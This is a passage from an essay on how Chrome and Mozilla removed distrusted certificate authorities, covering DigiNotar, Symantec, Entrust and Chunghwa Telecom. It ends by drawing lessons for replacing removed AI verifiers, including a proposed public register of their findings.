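| Entrust (US) | June 2024 | Worked until they expired | Entrust sold it to Sectigo in January 2025 |
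| Chunghwa Telecom (Taiwan) and Netlock (Hungary) | May 2025 | Worked until they expired | Chunghwa planned to regain Chrome's trust in 2026 |

### DigiNotar's break-in

The hacker entered DigiNotar's network on June 17, 2011 and issued the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19, canceled the false certificates it could find and hired investigators, but did not tell the browser makers. On August 28 a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning that Chrome had displayed, and the break-in became public. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) identified 531 false certificates. Someone had used one of them to intercept traffic to Google from roughly 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran.

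Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for removing DigiNotar completely. DigiNotar had kept quiet about the fraudulent certificates for six weeks, even though some were for Mozilla's own site. Nobody knew how many others existed, because the hacker had issued some without leaving proper records. And attackers were already using the certificates. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, also criticizes DigiNotar for not reporting the attack immediately.

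Earlier that year a hacker had obtained false certificates through Comodo, a much larger authority, and Mozilla had blocked only those certificates. Several readers of Mozilla's post called the difference in treatment unfair. Another replied that removing Comodo would have taught authorities to hide their mistakes. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, since Comodo had reported the attack at once and Mozilla knew which certificates to block. But Comodo's size may also have helped it avoid removal.

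The Dutch government first asked Mozilla to keep trusting the certificates that DigiNotar issued for government services, because it believed the hacker had not reached them. Mozilla agreed, but within days the government audited DigiNotar and changed its mind, and Mozilla dropped the exemption. This case suggests that a client that depends on a verifier is a poor judge of whether the verifier is safe to keep.

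On September 3, a director acting for the Dutch state took charge of DigiNotar's operations, which continued after the company went bankrupt on September 20. DigiNotar's certificates were also used outside the browser, for purposes such as legally binding signatures. The government and signature certificates remained in force until September 28, and most of the others until November 1. This gave lawyers, notaries and ministries a few weeks to replace them, which they would not have had if the company had simply shut down.

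### Symantec's long phase-out

Symantec was the third-largest authority, with about 17% of the market, so removing it overnight would have broken many websites. The case began on January 19, 2017, when someone posted a list of questionable Symantec certificates on a public Mozilla forum. Google concluded in *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) that Symantec had let several other organizations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security problems at those organizations. Google estimated that the problem affected at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated and put the number at 127.

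Google's first plan, in March 2017, was to accept only younger and younger Symantec certificates. SANS Internet Storm Center listed the proposed limits, which started at 33 months in June and fell to 21 months by September. After months of public debate, Google settled on a slower timetable:

- **December 1, 2017:** DigiCert starts issuing certificates for Symantec's customers on its own systems. Chrome will not trust anything that Symantec's old systems issue after this date.
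- **April 17, 2018:** Chrome stops trusting certificates that Symantec issued before June 1, 2016.
- **October 23, 2018:** Chrome starts to reject all the remaining certificates from the old systems.

Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* confirms that Google carried out the plan in this order and introduced the last step gradually over several weeks. The June 2016 dividing line was sensible because, after an incident in 2015, Google had required Symantec to log all its certificates publicly from that date, so outsiders could check the newer ones.

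Symantec had agreed only to let an independent company issue certificates on its behalf. It chose DigiCert, then decided to sell DigiCert its whole certificate business for $950 million and a minority stake. Customers therefore had a successor almost eleven months before the final deadline. The drawback was that Chrome kept trusting the riskiest certificates for 15 months after the first public warning. DigiNotar, a small company, got no such delay, although the evidence against it was also much worse.

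### Entrust's broken promises

Browsers removed Entrust even though there had been no break-in and no known victim. According to the company's incident report, *Entrust* (van Brouwershaven, 2024), someone told the company in March 2024 that more than ten of its extended validation certificates lacked a required link to its written policies. Entrust then found the same mistake in about 26,668 certificates.

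The rules gave Entrust five days to cancel certificates that were missing a required link. Entrust instead kept issuing them, argued that the missing link was harmless and proposed changing the rule. It gave in after strong criticism, but Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) shows that by May 1 it had canceled only 55% of them. It had canceled 26% of another batch of 1,176 faulty certificates.

Mozilla was patient at first. When a critic on Bugzilla, its bug tracker, asked to discuss removing Entrust, a reply from Mozilla's side called for "a balanced approach" and described Entrust as responsive. But in May, Mozilla (2024) pointed out that Entrust had promised in 2020, after similar failures, to act faster. It gave Entrust until June 7 to deliver a report with measurable commitments.

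Outsiders examined the report in public. One objected that a finished "improvement" had only created a committee, without any explanation of what the committee would decide. Another accused Entrust of charging extra for the automated tools that would have let customers replace certificates quickly, after promising for four years to encourage automation.

Google announced Entrust's removal on June 27, and Mozilla followed on July 31. In *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, Wilson (2024) wrote that Entrust's new commitments did not differ meaningfully from the ones it had broken. Entrust said it was disappointed and would continue its improvements.

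To keep its customers, Entrust arranged to vet applicants while another authority, SSL.com, would confirm that they controlled their web addresses and issue the certificates. Mozilla supported this because SSL.com would be responsible for any failure. The arrangement is a good model for keeping a removed verifier's useful staff at work without leaving the verifier in charge.

The newsletter webpki argued before the decision that Entrust's faults were serious but less so than those that had led to earlier removals, and that root programs such as Google's and Mozilla's had milder options, such as limiting Entrust to short-lived certificates for a year. But the case for removal was stronger than the trivial fault suggests. Quick cancellation protects users after a real attack, and an authority that needs months to replace harmless certificates might take as long to replace dangerous ones.

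### Chunghwa Telecom and Taiwan's government websites

On May 30, 2025, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock after July 31. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), Google accuses both companies of compliance failures and unmet commitments, in almost the same words as the announcement about Entrust, but lists no specific faults.

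Some of Chunghwa's faults were already public. DIGITIMES reported that in 2024 the authority Chunghwa ran for Taiwan's government issued more than 6,450 certificates with a technical error and failed to cancel them all within five days. On the fact-checking site Cofacts, Lin cites an interview in which Chunghwa's chairman admitted that his team had reacted too slowly to rule changes but denied any security problem. The chairman expected to help more than 10,000 government and business websites get new certificates.

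Chunghwa moved quickly once it had a deadline. The chairman apologized publicly on June 19 and said the company had already updated or converted 95.4% of the affected certificates, according to TVBS. Jing and Chen (2025) report in *CHT completes Google certificate renewal, aims to restore trust list by 2Q26* that it finished on July 25, six days before the cut-off. The new certificates lasted up to a year, so they would cover many customers until mid-2026, about when Chunghwa hoped to be back on Chrome's list. The cut-off therefore worked more as a suspension than a removal, as long as Chunghwa could meet that target.

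In Taiwan, opposition legislator Ko Ju-chun called the decision a "nuclear disaster" for digital trust (Taipei Times (2025)). The Ministry of Digital Affairs replied in *The Government had Proactively Deploys Dual Certificate Mechanism* that government websites had been adding a second certificate from another authority since March, so that they could switch if one failed. In July, however, Ko found 14 government websites that still relied on Chunghwa alone, including one of the ministry's own (Taipei Times (2025)). In its *調查報告*, the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, examined whether the ministry and Chunghwa had done their duty.

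Mozilla had earlier planned for Firefox to stop trusting all of the government's certificates on April 15, 2025, but Chunghwa and the ministry argued that this would cut people off from public services. Mozilla then agreed to reject only certificates issued after that date (DIGITIMES).

### How the cut-off date works

Chrome uses the public logs to tell old certificates from new ones. In Entrust's case, the method worked as follows:

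1. Google announced a cut-off of October 31, 2024, and later moved it to November 11.
2. Until then, customers could still get a certificate from Entrust or move to another authority.
3. When Chrome received an Entrust certificate, it looked for the earliest timestamp from a public log.
4. If the timestamp was no later than November 11, Chrome accepted the certificate until its normal expiry date. If it was later, Chrome showed a full-page warning.
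5. Certificates could last at most 398 days, so every accepted one had expired by mid-December 2025.

| Certificate logged | Chrome's response | Last possible day of use |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2024, for one year | Accepts it | March 1, 2025 |
| November 11, 2024, for 398 days | Accepts it | December 14, 2025 |
| November 12, 2024 | Shows a warning | None |

A website with the first certificate had almost four months after the cut-off to find another authority. DigiCert warned Entrust's customers that renewing with Entrust would not help, because the new certificate would have a timestamp after the cut-off. Unlike under the EU's AI Act, sound certificates did not need a new authority to take responsibility for them. Future phase-outs will be shorter, because the maximum life of a new certificate fell to 200 days in March 2026.

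The method works less smoothly outside Chrome. Apple set its cut-off at November 15 and Mozilla at November 30, so one browser could accept a website that another rejected. *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* (Ayer, 2024) describes a more serious problem with programs other than browsers, such as those that connect servers to one another. Many of these programs copy Mozilla's list of authorities but cannot read the cut-off dates. Most would go on accepting new Entrust certificates. A few would reject even the old ones, causing disruption that the cut-off was meant to spare users.

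Firefox also relied on the issue date the authority wrote in the certificate, not on a log's timestamp, so a dishonest authority could backdate new certificates. Ayer thought that the cut-off therefore offered almost no security, and that its real purpose was to retire an authority that was not immediately dangerous. He suggested instead rejecting certificates that expired after a fixed date, because backdating a certificate would not make it last longer.

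Rejecting only the DigiNotar certificates issued after a cut-off date would have been unsafe, even if all of them were accurately dated. With a cut-off of August 31, 2011, the attackers could have kept using the false Google certificate, which was dated July 10 and did not expire until July 2013. The hacker could also have produced false certificates that looked identical to genuine ones, including their dates. When some of a verifier's past work may be false and nobody can tell which, all of it has to be rejected.

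### Removal without a hearing

In a comment on Mozilla's 2011 announcement, a reader, Ken Dawber, complained that the company was acting as "judge, jury and executioner" and hurting DigiNotar's innocent customers. He wanted outsiders to decide the case while a competent authority temporarily took over. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that this would not stop the false certificates already in use. He added that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that people who disagreed could use another browser.

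Veditz was right about the emergency, but his second argument is weaker, particularly when applied to Google today. About two thirds of web browsing takes place in Chrome, and a shop cannot tell its customers to switch browsers. A certificate authority that loses Chrome's trust therefore loses nearly all its business selling certificates for public websites. Companies can set Chrome to keep trusting a removed authority on their own computers, but this helps only with internal sites.

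Browser makers also have commercial interests in the outcome. Google runs its own certificate authority. Mozilla helped found Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, and Google sponsors it. Removing a paid authority could send its customers to these services. When Mozilla agrees with Google about a removal, that agreement is also less independent than it looks, because most of Mozilla's income comes from a deal that makes Google the default search engine in Firefox.

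There is little sign that these interests decided the four cases. Outsiders found many of the faults, the authorities admitted most of them, and anyone can read the incident reports. Public argument also changed some decisions, including the Symantec timetable and Mozilla's plan for Chunghwa. But an authority that thinks it has been treated unfairly can only try to persuade the company that made the decision. The FCC answered the Chinese laboratories' arguments individually, but Google did not have to do the same for Entrust.

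A court would probably offer little help to a removed authority. The authority could not easily make Alpine's argument against FINRA, because no law requires websites to use an authority that Google trusts. It could bring a competition claim, but it would have to overcome a long public record of its own mistakes.

An outside review would be easy to add in cases like Entrust's. Google announced the Entrust cut-off more than four months before it took effect, and the Chunghwa cut-off two months before. A small panel with no stake in the certificate business could have reviewed the evidence in that time without delaying either cut-off. In an emergency, the browser maker could act first and let the panel review the decision afterward.

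### Why websites could switch, and what AI lacks

Chunghwa's customers could replace thousands of certificates in about two months because replacing a certificate is a standard task that takes little effort. Dozens of authorities sell certificates that do the same job, and some issue them automatically within minutes. The new authority only has to confirm that the customer controls the web address, so it does not need the old authority's files. Chrome also lets website operators simulate a cut-off in advance to see whether their sites would still work.

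AI verification has almost none of this:

- **Rival verifiers:** few organizations can test the most advanced models.
- **A standard product:** two verifiers may use different tests, so a new one cannot simply issue the same finding again.
- **Easy access:** a new verifier needs secure access to secret models before it can start.
- **Public records:** no log lists every finding, so officials may not know who relies on a removed verifier.
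- **Automatic enforcement:** a browser checks a certificate at every visit, whereas an AI audit comes with no such check on the auditor's status.

The public record would be the easiest of these to create. A state could require verifiers to register each finding on the day they issue it, including the system's name and version but no confidential details. If the state later removed a verifier for slow or sloppy paperwork, it could let the registered findings stand for a fixed time and reject anything newer. Without a register, a removed verifier could backdate a report, and a client would have no independent proof that an honest report was issued in time.
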